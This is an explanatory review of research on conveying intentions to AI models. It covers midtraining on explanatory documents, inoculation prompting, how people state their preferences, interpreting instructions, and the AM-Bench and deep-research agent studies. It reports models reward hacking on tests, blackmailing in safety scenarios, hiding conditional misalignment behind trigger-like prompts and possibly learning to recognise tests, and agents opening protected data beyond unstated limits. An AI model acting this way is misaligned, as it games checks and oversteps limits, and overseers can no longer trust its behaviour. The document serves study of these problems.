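The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Baines and colleagues accept that documents help when the examples that follow are complete and consistent. Kutasov and colleagues say that documents don't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They still disagree about how far documents can make up for missing or wrong examples. On the evidence so far, documents help somewhat with missing examples and unreliably with wrong ones.

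Large companies' training data surely contains wrong examples, such as coding tasks that reward a program for passing the tests without solving the problem. The experiment with 164 examples is therefore relevant despite its very artificial setting. But companies also use a great deal of consistent safety training, which the charter experiment left out. Its models had only a tenth of the usual fine-tuning data for general instructions, and most conditions had a single training run.

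The ship examples were also extremely terse. A typical answer named a voyage and a crew but gave no reason, and examples of that kind had very little effect on Claude. Baines and colleagues tried to meet this objection by adding phrases about the charter to the answers, but this made little difference. A passing mention isn't much of an explanation, however, so a fuller test would use answers that apply the charter's rules step by step.

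Anthropic's experiments are the most realistic, and the company has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in its tests. But Anthropic changed much else about its safety training at the same time, so explanations alone may not account for that result. The controlled comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence, though Anthropic was assessing its own product on only a few kinds of scenario. Li and colleagues' work isn't fully independent support either, because three of its five researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*. OpenAI's researchers say midtraining might make a model better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved, and none of these results rules that out.

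### Explaining a bad example away

Developers use midtraining to explain good examples so that a model learns more from them. They can also explain a bad example so that the model learns less from it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that asking for a habit during training can stop a model from keeping it afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. They then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training. The resulting model answered new questions in English but still often in capitals. When the sentence mentioned capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

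According to the researchers, the sentence makes the trait less surprising. As an invented example, suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the sentence and 95% of the time with it. Adding the sentence then reduces the surprise of a Spanish answer from 6.6 bits to 0.07. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the examples, so the model has almost nothing left to learn about answering in Spanish. The sentence doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so the model still learns them.

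Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea mathematically for models that learn from rewards. If the rewarded properties are independent of each other, the best policy after training satisfies

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀ is the policy before training and π* the policy after it, x is the request and y the response. Each cᵢ scores how well the response shows one rewarded property, such as being correct or being in Spanish. β limits how far training moves the model, and K(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A sentence in the request that asks for Spanish raises log π₀ for Spanish responses by roughly as much as the Spanish term would have. Training then only has to add the other terms, so the model stops responding in Spanish when the sentence is removed.

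Inoculation can also prevent more worrying side effects. Models trained on insecure code often start giving malicious answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, the model still learned to write insecure code, but its malicious answers on other subjects almost disappeared. A sentence of similar form that mentioned coding but not the errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the words mattered.

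Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against cheating on tests. In the training prompts, they explicitly asked for code that works only on the given test cases, and the model learned less of that habit. They also found that a prompt works better if it brings out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training, which fits the idea that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising.

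Inoculation doesn't entirely remove the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but could still behave maliciously when a prompt resembled the inoculating sentence, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning. Both methods are closer to Anthropic's own use of inoculation in training.

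Diluting the bad examples hid the problem in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave malicious answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python code.

### What a model endorses and what it does

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to inoculate a model with many documents instead of one sentence. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting *reward hacking*, or earning rewards by cheating, as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents and then rewarded it for cheating on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong.

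After learning to cheat, the model trained on the documents misbehaved more widely than a model that had never seen them, even though the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. On a combined misbehaviour scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A single inoculating sentence during the same training kept the score about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

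Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In a separate test, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views once it learned to cheat. Pretraining has presumably linked cheating with bad character many times, and 56,000 more documents about cheating may even strengthen that link. Their suggestion would also help explain why the invented charter was easy to teach. However, Llama saw the documents only after its chat training, and earlier midtraining might work better.

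In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word to avoid the associations of existing ones. In their documents, it names a special mode in which AIs may give harmful advice for research purposes. They then trained a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice while telling it that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better, and the new method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

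A model's stated values can be a poor guide to how it will act. Baines and colleagues quizzed two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one that followed the charter 90% of the time and one that followed it 13% of the time. Both recalled the rules about equally well, recited them when asked how they would pick a crew, and claimed about equally often to put rules before profit. In a related experiment, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

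Kutasov and colleagues found a better match between knowledge of the constitution and behavior in Claude. Among models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitutional documents, those that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. But these models had only a little general training afterwards, and none of it conflicted with the constitution. Even so, they answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did.

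The ship experiments suggest one partial remedy, which is to state the rules in the prompt. When Baines and colleagues had a Gemma model choose a crew, only a prompt that spelled out the rules of its charter made a significant difference, and reminding the model of the charter by name just before it chose did not.

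## Preferences people cannot fully put into words

An owner who wants a good cup of tea or an email that sounds right usually has no full list of rules for it, unlike the inventors of the charter for trading ships, who could write down all of its rules. Even an agent that interpreted every sentence perfectly could act only on what its owner managed to say, and several things can stop an owner from putting a preference into words.

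One obstacle is that people have skills they can't explain. Someone carrying a full tray across a room keeps correcting its tilt without knowing how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge* and observed that we can know more than we can tell. Taste and style are also hard to put into words, because people recognise them far more easily than they define them. A person may see at once that a draft email doesn't sound like them, yet be unable to say what is wrong with it.

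People rarely have the numbers they need to weigh one aim against another. A tenant may want a quiet street and a big kitchen but not know how much extra rent each is worth. Some preferences don't exist until the person sees the options, so somebody who has never looked at sofas can't find out which one they want by thinking harder. In anchoring experiments, for instance, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay, yet the prices they give for related products still follow a sensible order. Economists call this *coherent arbitrariness*. Schilbach (2020) teaches it in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, alongside evidence that people misreport their own reasons.

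### Wrong about reasons, often right about weights

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. In an older experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord in motion. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Those who had earlier seen a useless hint all credited that one instead.

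In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Memorizing pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled the chance, from 10% to 20%, that students would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The students remembered the word pairs but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

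Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what would plausibly cause such choices. They admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies show how people can go wrong but not how often. Their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection could reveal the process. A shopper might know exactly how they compared the stockings without knowing that the stockings' position affected the comparison.

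Observing the shoppers wouldn't solve this problem either. A robot that relied on their choices instead of their explanations would conclude that people prefer stockings on the right, which is no closer to what they want.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side, from five studies with 1,144 people. In some of these, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they rated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. For films,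 the correlation was 0.57.

Other people then saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights, which is inverse reinforcement learning done by humans. Their correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their preferences that an observer can't easily infer. But accuracy was measured against a model fitted to the same choices, so the study can't show that people's reports are better than a good algorithm with 100 choices to learn from.

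The task also made reporting easier than it is in everyday life, because the researchers told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose and gave them the list of nine features. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without these participants the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it. An agent would therefore have to check an owner's stated weights against some of their actual choices before relying on the weights.

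Sometimes no set of fixed weights can capture a person's preferences. A second bathroom may matter a lot and a fifth not at all, but a single weight per bathroom values both equally. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming fixed weights when they don't apply can distort rankings and comparisons of which criteria matter most. In its real-world data, no formula based on the criteria scores could explain a large part of the variation in people's judgements.

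### When explaining a preference changes it

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who just rated the jams. According to JoVE's teaching guide to the experiment, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, searching for reasons probably drew the students' attention to noticeable but irrelevant features.

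The experiment was small, and agreement with experts is a questionable test of whether people know which jam they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people who have analysed their reasons may have better-informed attitudes, but argue that the analysis can have drawbacks because people often form satisfactory preferences without it. If they are right, an assistant that asks people why they like an option before asking which one they prefer may change their answer.

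### Speakers who think they were clear

People also overestimate how well others understand them. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people read ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", to convey one particular meaning. Across 40 pairs, listeners understood 61% of the time. Speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, while 37 people who overheard the recordings and knew the intended meaning estimated 56%. Saying a sentence therefore seems to make people overconfident in a way that knowing its meaning alone does not.

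The university's news report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, states that speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong 46% of the time. The published figures fit together better if speakers failed to notice 46% of misunderstandings and mistook 12% of successes for failures. They would then report success 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 = 72% of the time, which matches the published figure.

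*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), from the same university, repeated the finding with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers who sat back to back. Each phrase had four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question or an accusation of infidelity. Listeners identified the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Speakers thought the figure was 70% and listeners thought it was 85%. Even Americans who knew no Chinese believed they had understood 65% of the recordings, when they had understood 35%.

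These phrases were ambiguous by design and the listeners couldn't ask questions, so the results apply more directly to notes and emails than to conversation. A written instruction to an agent is a lot like a note, and it lacks the tone of voice that these speakers relied on. In *Closeness-communication bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that people overestimated how clearly they communicated, and did so more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. An owner may therefore become less careful when instructing a robot they have had for years.

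### How much a written summary keeps

A language model might be able to describe preferences that people can't put into words by studying their choices. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a model read some of a person's ratings and write a *value profile*, a short description of the values behind them. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. For comparison, they trained separate copies of the second model to predict those ratings from the ratings the first model had read, from demographic details, or with no information about the person.

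They measured each model's *loss*, its average surprise at the rating the person really gave. The usable information in a description D is how much it reduces this loss:

I(D) = L(nothing) − L(D)

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with their earlier ratings, and 0.85 with a profile based on those ratings. The ratings then contain 0.20 units of usable information and the profile contains 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

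In the experiments, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% on each of the four largest datasets. The ratings predicted best, followed by the profiles. Demographic details usually predicted worst, except in a political survey, where party allegiance was very informative.

The 70% is a share of what the ratings revealed, which may be much less than everything the person wants. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" are named values, rights and duties rather than people, so a summary in words should work unusually well there. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted everybody into just two profiles, they kept 60% of the usable information in the toxicity ratings and 51% in the political survey. Summaries probably work well in these cases because people differ in a few ways that English has words for.

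*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) compresses recorded choices between chatbot answers into a short list of principles. For each choice, a language model suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar principles, tests how often each one predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the most predictive ones as a constitution.

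The researchers tested whether such a list could override a model's own preferences by reversing 648 human choices, then using half to write a constitution and half to test it. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 61% of the time with the constitution and 34% without it. The constitution did nearly as well as simply reversing GPT-4o's usual judgements, which would have given about 66% agreement. On the original choices, a constitution didn't improve agreement, because GPT-4o's preferences already matched most people's.

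Putting preferences into words doesn't remove the ambiguity of the choices behind them. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions, or lists of written principles, may explain the same choices equally well, just as several reward functions can. Some principles also describe habits that few people would endorse. In two large collections of choices, people preferred the answer in about 57% of cases where a model judged it overly long. This resembles the preference for the stockings on the right, but a person could read the principle and delete it. Removing the habit from thousands of recorded choices would be much harder.

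### Style and the later tests of personalisation

Writing style is one of the clearest cases in which examples have worked well. In the 2024 user study where training on samples won 68.8% of comparisons, people wrote emails such as a request for feedback from an adviser. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* reports that a model with no information about the user won 27.3% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same samples won 55.5%, so part of the advantage came from the training method. The comparison with prompts is dated, since newer models can probably learn more from samples in a prompt than GPT-4 could.

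Researchers have since studied how an agent should store what it learns about a person. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), for example, compares training a model on the user's data with giving it the user's full history, a written profile or a few relevant excerpts. *Less Is Personal* (2026) warns that a fixed profile may leave out details that a particular request depends on. Its method selects past records for each request and checks whether they help more than similar records from somebody else, because otherwise a model may only seem to know the user.

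A summary may sometimes be easier for a model to use than the history it came from. In shopping tasks, *APeB* (2026) replaced users' histories with written preferences extracted from them. This helped GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 slightly and made no difference to GPT-5.2. But the models made poor use of histories in general, so the result doesn't show that the summaries kept everything important.

Sorensen and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote their profiles, so better profiles are possible. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write profiles without requiring users to describe themselves. It rewards the model when a judge can use a profile to pick out that user's other behaviour from a mixture of several users' records, and can also match the behaviour back to the profile.

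### Reacting to a guess or a draft

People don't have to volunteer their preferences, because an agent can show them a draft or a guess and let them object. When people steered an image model, choosing among suggestions worked better than rewriting the prompt.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this reply with guesses about people's preferences. A language model identified ten dimensions on which films differ, such as emotional depth and humour, and ten more for moral dilemmas. About 450 people in each experiment then made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, some saw three guesses about what the choice revealed, for instance that they love emotional films. One group could keep or remove each guess, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale.

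The method combines the choices and the corrections by finding the weights θ that minimize

−Σₜ log σ(yₜ uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here uₜ lists how the two options in choice t differ on the ten dimensions, yₜ is 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second, and σ turns the result into a probability. The first term fits the weights to the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the average of the guesses after the person's corrections, and μ determines how strongly.

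Without any comments from participants, the named dimensions improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. For dilemmas, participants' corrections then added 4.5 points when they kept or removed guesses, and 2.3 when they changed the strength. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, while keeping or removing guesses made no significant difference (−0.7 points).

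Reactions can reveal information that a few choices don't, but the gains were modest. They were largest after only a few choices and shrank as choices accumulated, which suggests that the corrections mostly saved time. For dilemmas, the best value of μ was usually between 0.01 and 1, but the researchers had used 2 during the experiment, which gave the participants' corrections too much weight.

People preferred the corrected summaries even when these predicted no better than the uncorrected ones. Among the participants who kept or removed guesses about films, the preference averaged about one point on a six-point scale. So a user who reads a profile and says "Yes, that's me" gives only weak evidence that it is right. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were also satisfied with plausible explanations.

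Dialogue is also limited because people correct only the misunderstandings they notice. In 61% of the rounds with Mandarin-speaking listeners, both the speaker and the listener believed they had succeeded, but they were wrong in about half of those rounds. A draft makes such mistakes easier to notice because the person can look at the result. But a draft can also shape a preference that is still forming. For example, an agent that shows an expensive sofa first may raise what its owner is willing to pay for the rest.

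Drafts have one clear advantage over asking for a description, because they bring up features nobody would have thought to mention. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that tried to explain which of two replies had changed a reader's mind. Features that a model suggested without seeing any replies were among the most useful when the researchers used only a few, but adding more of them soon stopped helping. The model needed examples to find the other useful features.

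The table below sorts some common intentions by the methods that convey them well. "Examples" includes demonstrations, samples and choices. Few experiments have compared the methods on the same intention, so parts of the table are based on judgement.

| Intention | Conveyed well by | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never carry boiling water past the children | Words | Uneventful trips don't reveal what the owner forbids |
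| Don't protect the dead phone from coffee | Words | It is an exception that the agent would not guess |
| Keep spam and insults out of the comments | Words, if the agent already knows the categories | A short description covers many cases |
| Write emails that sound like me | Examples | People recognise their style more easily than they describe it |
| Carry a full tray without spilling | Examples | The skill is tacit |
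| Find a home with the right balance of rent, space and quiet | Both | Words name the features, and choices help set their weights |
| Choose a sofa for a room I haven't furnished yet | Both | The preference forms as the person sees options and comments on them |
| Learn from my choices, but ignore my bad habits | Both | Choices reveal the habits, and only the person can disown them |

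## What instructions leave to interpretation

An owner may struggle to describe how their emails should sound, but even a simple meal order leaves some requirements unstated. In a 1992 example that Recanati recounts in *The Limits of Expressibility* (2002), the philosopher John Searle walks into a restaurant and says "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." He takes it for granted, without saying so, that the waiter won't deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets.

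Searle could add "on a plate, in front of me", which rules out putting the food in his pockets. The waiter could still bring a plate the size of a coin, or nail a lid over the food. Recanati explains that adding clauses can never make every assumption explicit, because the list has no end and each new clause relies on further assumptions for its own interpretation. The assumptions also help determine what counts as obeying. In a country where steaks normally came encased in concrete, the waiter would be right to bring one that way.

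Following an instruction can take background knowledge, even to act on a single word. Searle holds that "cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", and that people know from experience how to cut each thing. Somebody who stabs the lawn with a knife or drives a lawnmower over the cake has disobeyed. But at a firm that sells strips of turf, slicing the grass would be correct.

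In 1969, Searle himself had defended the principle that "whatever can be meant can be said", which implies that words can state an intention outright. Recanati argues that the principle, taken at face value, conflicts with the restaurant example, though Searle denied any conflict in *Literal meaning* (1978). A weaker version still holds, since an owner who hints "It's cold in here" can say "Close the window" instead. But the owner still relies on the robot to know that it shouldn't close the window on the cat.

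Relying on shared assumptions also saves effort. Recanati quotes the philosopher Jerrold Katz, who thought that speakers could in principle spell everything out, but only at absurd length. When a tiresome guest leaves, people say "Thank God, he's gone" without specifying which man has left which room.

Searle's view is a minority one. Most theorists of meaning hold that a sentence's meaning determines what would make it true, once the context has settled who "I" is and when "now" is. But a robot needs the missing assumptions whether they belong to the meaning of the order or to the background.

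### Plus and quus

A waiter who brings a steak in concrete has misunderstood the order. In 1982, Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work to develop a more radical argument that there may be no definite meaning to misunderstand.

Suppose somebody has never added a number as large as 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic tells them that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" they have always meant "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in every other case. The sceptic's claim is ridiculous, but the person has to find some fact about themselves that makes it false. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the argument runs roughly like this:

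1. The person has done a finite number of sums, and all of them fit both plus and quus.
2. The person may also have learned a general rule, such as "count the two piles together". But the rule consists of words, and their past uses fit more than one meaning too. "Count" might mean "count, unless a pile has 57 things in it, and then say five".
3. A second rule that explains how to interpret the first has the same problem, and so does a third.
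4. The person's inclination to answer with the ordinary sum doesn't settle the matter. Some numbers are too large for anybody to add, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits every inclination the person has.
5. Therefore nothing in the person's behaviour, rules or inclinations determines which function they meant.

Better evidence wouldn't help, because the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind. Kripke also rejects the reply that plus is simpler than quus. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise found that simplicity couldn't separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, though for different reasons.

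*Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes Wittgenstein's statement of the paradox: "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". The same page gives a less mathematical example, in which somebody who has only ever applied the word "bos" to cows sees a purple cow. Their past usage doesn't settle whether the word applies to it. A household robot could have the same problem with the instruction "Put the cups in the dishwasher" if one of the cups is a silver trophy.

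A sentence, like a demonstration, fits more than one intention. Zhang and colleagues call observations "inadequate". If they mean that no finite number of observations can single out one intention, then words are inadequate for the same reason.

But the argument doesn't weaken the claim that observations take too long to collect. A sentence can rule out many hypotheses even if some absurd ones remain. In the earlier example with the mug, two words added to a demonstration nearly settled what the owner wanted.

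### What shared practice supplies

Kripke thought the sceptic's conclusion, that nobody ever means anything, was "insane and intolerable". He found a solution in Wittgenstein that depends on the people around the speaker. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it, we can judge that somebody means green by "green" if they use the word as the rest of us do. A child who answers 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't respond as other people do, so a teacher corrects them. This explains how people can be entitled to say what somebody means even without the kind of fact the sceptic asked for.

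A language model has something similar. Its training text contains a huge number of sentences that use "plus", "cup" and "steak" in the ordinary way, and further training corrects many of the model's departures from that usage. So nobody has to warn a modern agent about the concrete. This is a good practical reply to Searle's list of absurdities, and much better than the one engineers had when they programmed robots by hand.

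Agreement on how to apply an instruction in past cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. Sometimes there is no shared practice to copy. If an owner tells an assistant to keep their calendar private, people may well disagree about whether it can tell another company's assistant which hours are free. Households also have their own practices. A robot can learn from text written by millions of strangers what "the good cups" usually means, but not which cups a particular family keeps for visitors.

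### Programs, orders and contracts

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers have long faced the same problem in practice. In *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea of instructing computers in English. He thought the narrowness of formal notation, which supporters of the idea saw as a burden, was its main strength, because a few simple rules decide whether a formal text is legitimate, and they exclude much of the nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He also doubted that a machine that accepted English would save much work, since communicating with it would create new work for both the person and the machine.

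Dijkstra was right about precision, but a precise program can still fail to do what its user wants. A reward of +1 for each delivered cup is clear, but it leaves out everything else the owner cares about. No programming language has a built-in command for "be careful". When a language model turns an English request into a program, it chooses one of several possible meanings of the request, and the program expresses only that meaning.

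*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), published by the Australian Army Research Centre, applies a similar argument to armies. It calls natural language "the crucial bottleneck" for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Programming languages are designed for commanding machines, while natural language evolved among early humans who sometimes cooperated and sometimes competed. Freestone compares it with honest and deceptive signals in animals. Bees tell their sisters honestly where to find pollen because they share most of their genes, whereas a threatened cat arches its back to look bigger than it is. Human language has to serve both cooperation and competition, so Freestone expects it to mix honesty and deception.

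Armies already standardize their language to reduce misunderstandings, and Freestone thinks they could partly do the same with AI. But in Freestone's view, even an agent that understood orders as reliably as a soldier does would be unsuited to high-stakes tasks. The paper recommends using such systems for summaries, queries and translation, but not for work that requires a lot of trust or autonomous decisions.

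The caution is sensible, but the evolutionary argument is a weak basis for it. A trait can be useful for things it didn't evolve to do, as hands are for playing the piano. The origin of language also doesn't show how often a particular agent will misread a particular order, but researchers can measure that. A fixed code works only for situations its designers foresaw, and people want agents partly to handle unforeseen ones.

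Contracts are a closer comparison because people write them knowing they are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a badly specified reward function to a contract that doesn't cover every eventuality. Nobody can foresee everything, and some things are too costly to write down or too hard for a court to verify. If a contract pays somebody to carry boxes across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way, a human worker will still walk around it, but a robot given only the written reward has no incentive to.

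The worker's contract is no more detailed than the robot's, but the worker knows what people generally expect, and courts and customs supply terms that the contract omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system would need a way to fill in such terms itself. Language models have made this much easier since 2018. Today's models contain common knowledge about vases, but they still have to determine which unwritten terms apply to the current job.

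Different models can apply the same written principles to the same conversation and disagree on whether a response followed a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) shows this using 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chats. Legal systems limit such disagreements by amending unclear laws and giving judges conventions for interpreting them. The researchers tried a version of each, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret the rules. Both made the models' judgments more consistent.

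Consistency is useful because a company that publishes a rule wants to know how its model will apply it. But models that agree can all be wrong, especially if they were trained on much the same text. Rewriting a rule may also make it clearer without bringing it closer to what its authors wanted.

Some developers now treat instructions as evidence about what a person wants. In the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI asks models to serve what people value within certain limits, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for judgement when an instruction doesn't cover a situation. The agent then has to notice that something is missing and either guess well or ask.

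### Removing a goal, a fact or a limit

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when a request leaves something out. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from an access log. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are either vague or missing. The context is the information needed to do the job, such as which file to use. The constraints are limits on how to do it, such as which data the agent may not open.

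In one task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file. The vague version is for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with no goal only names the file. In another task, the complete request specifies which sales figures are authoritative, the vague version refers to the available sources, and the version with missing context omits the guidance.

Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. An automatic check counted a run as successful only if the agent had finished the original task and respected the original constraints, including any that the request no longer stated.

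| What the request lacked | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Important context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

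Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong. Without clear context, they also used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with a complete request, probably because they were searching through possible sources. Without constraints, they finished as often as with a complete request but broke the rules nearly every time, so a user who looked only at the result would see a completed task.

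The zero in the last row comes from a harsher test than it may appear. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that opened protected information or worked outside the constraints, then judged them by rules that the request didn't mention. No agent could guess the arbitrary rules, but a careful employee would suspect some of the others, such as a rule against opening a file of credentials to finish a routine job. The overall score doesn't separate the two kinds.

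A model's success with complete requests poorly predicted its success with incomplete ones. The two OpenAI models, both versions of GPT-5.6, succeeded more often than any other model when the request was complete, but less often, on average, when it was incomplete.

### What the agents' own questions could have recovered

The agents could stop and ask for information, but nobody replied. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced the result with the same model and harness's average result on the complete version of the task. For example, if an agent asks in 30 of 100 runs, finishes none of those 30, and succeeds 80% of the time with the complete request, the estimate adds 24 successes.

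On this estimate, answers would have raised completion by 15.4 percentage points for requests with unclear or missing goals and by 8.0 points for those with unclear or missing context. For constraints, completion would have risen by only 1.2 points, because most agents had completed the task anyway. Compliance with the constraints would have risen by 4.5 points, to just 30.1%.

The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's answer restores everything the request left out. It still shows little benefit for constraints, because the agents rarely asked about them. The published gains suggest that agents asked in about a third of the runs where the goal was missing and about 4% of those where constraints were missing, assuming that agents that stopped to ask almost never succeeded and that the tasks they asked about were typical.

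This result weakens the hope that dialogue will fill the gaps in an instruction. A missing goal is obvious because the agent can't choose its next step, but an agent that hasn't been told about a prohibition still has a goal, a file and a working tool, so it can continue without asking. Limits are hard to learn from observation for a similar reason, so an owner who worries about boiling water near the children will have to tell the robot without waiting for it to ask.

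How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete tasks on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. So a developer may be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

A similar problem arises with *deep research agents*, which search the web over many steps and produce long answers with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by studying what people leave out of their questions to these agents. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked such an agent questions from their own work and rewrote each question until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. In these cases,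 45% of the first questions omitted the scope (such as a period or a group of patients), 37% omitted the right technical term, and 33% omitted a preference about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the answers against the original questions. Removing all of it lowered three agents' scores by 26% to 65%. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered them more than removing preferences did.

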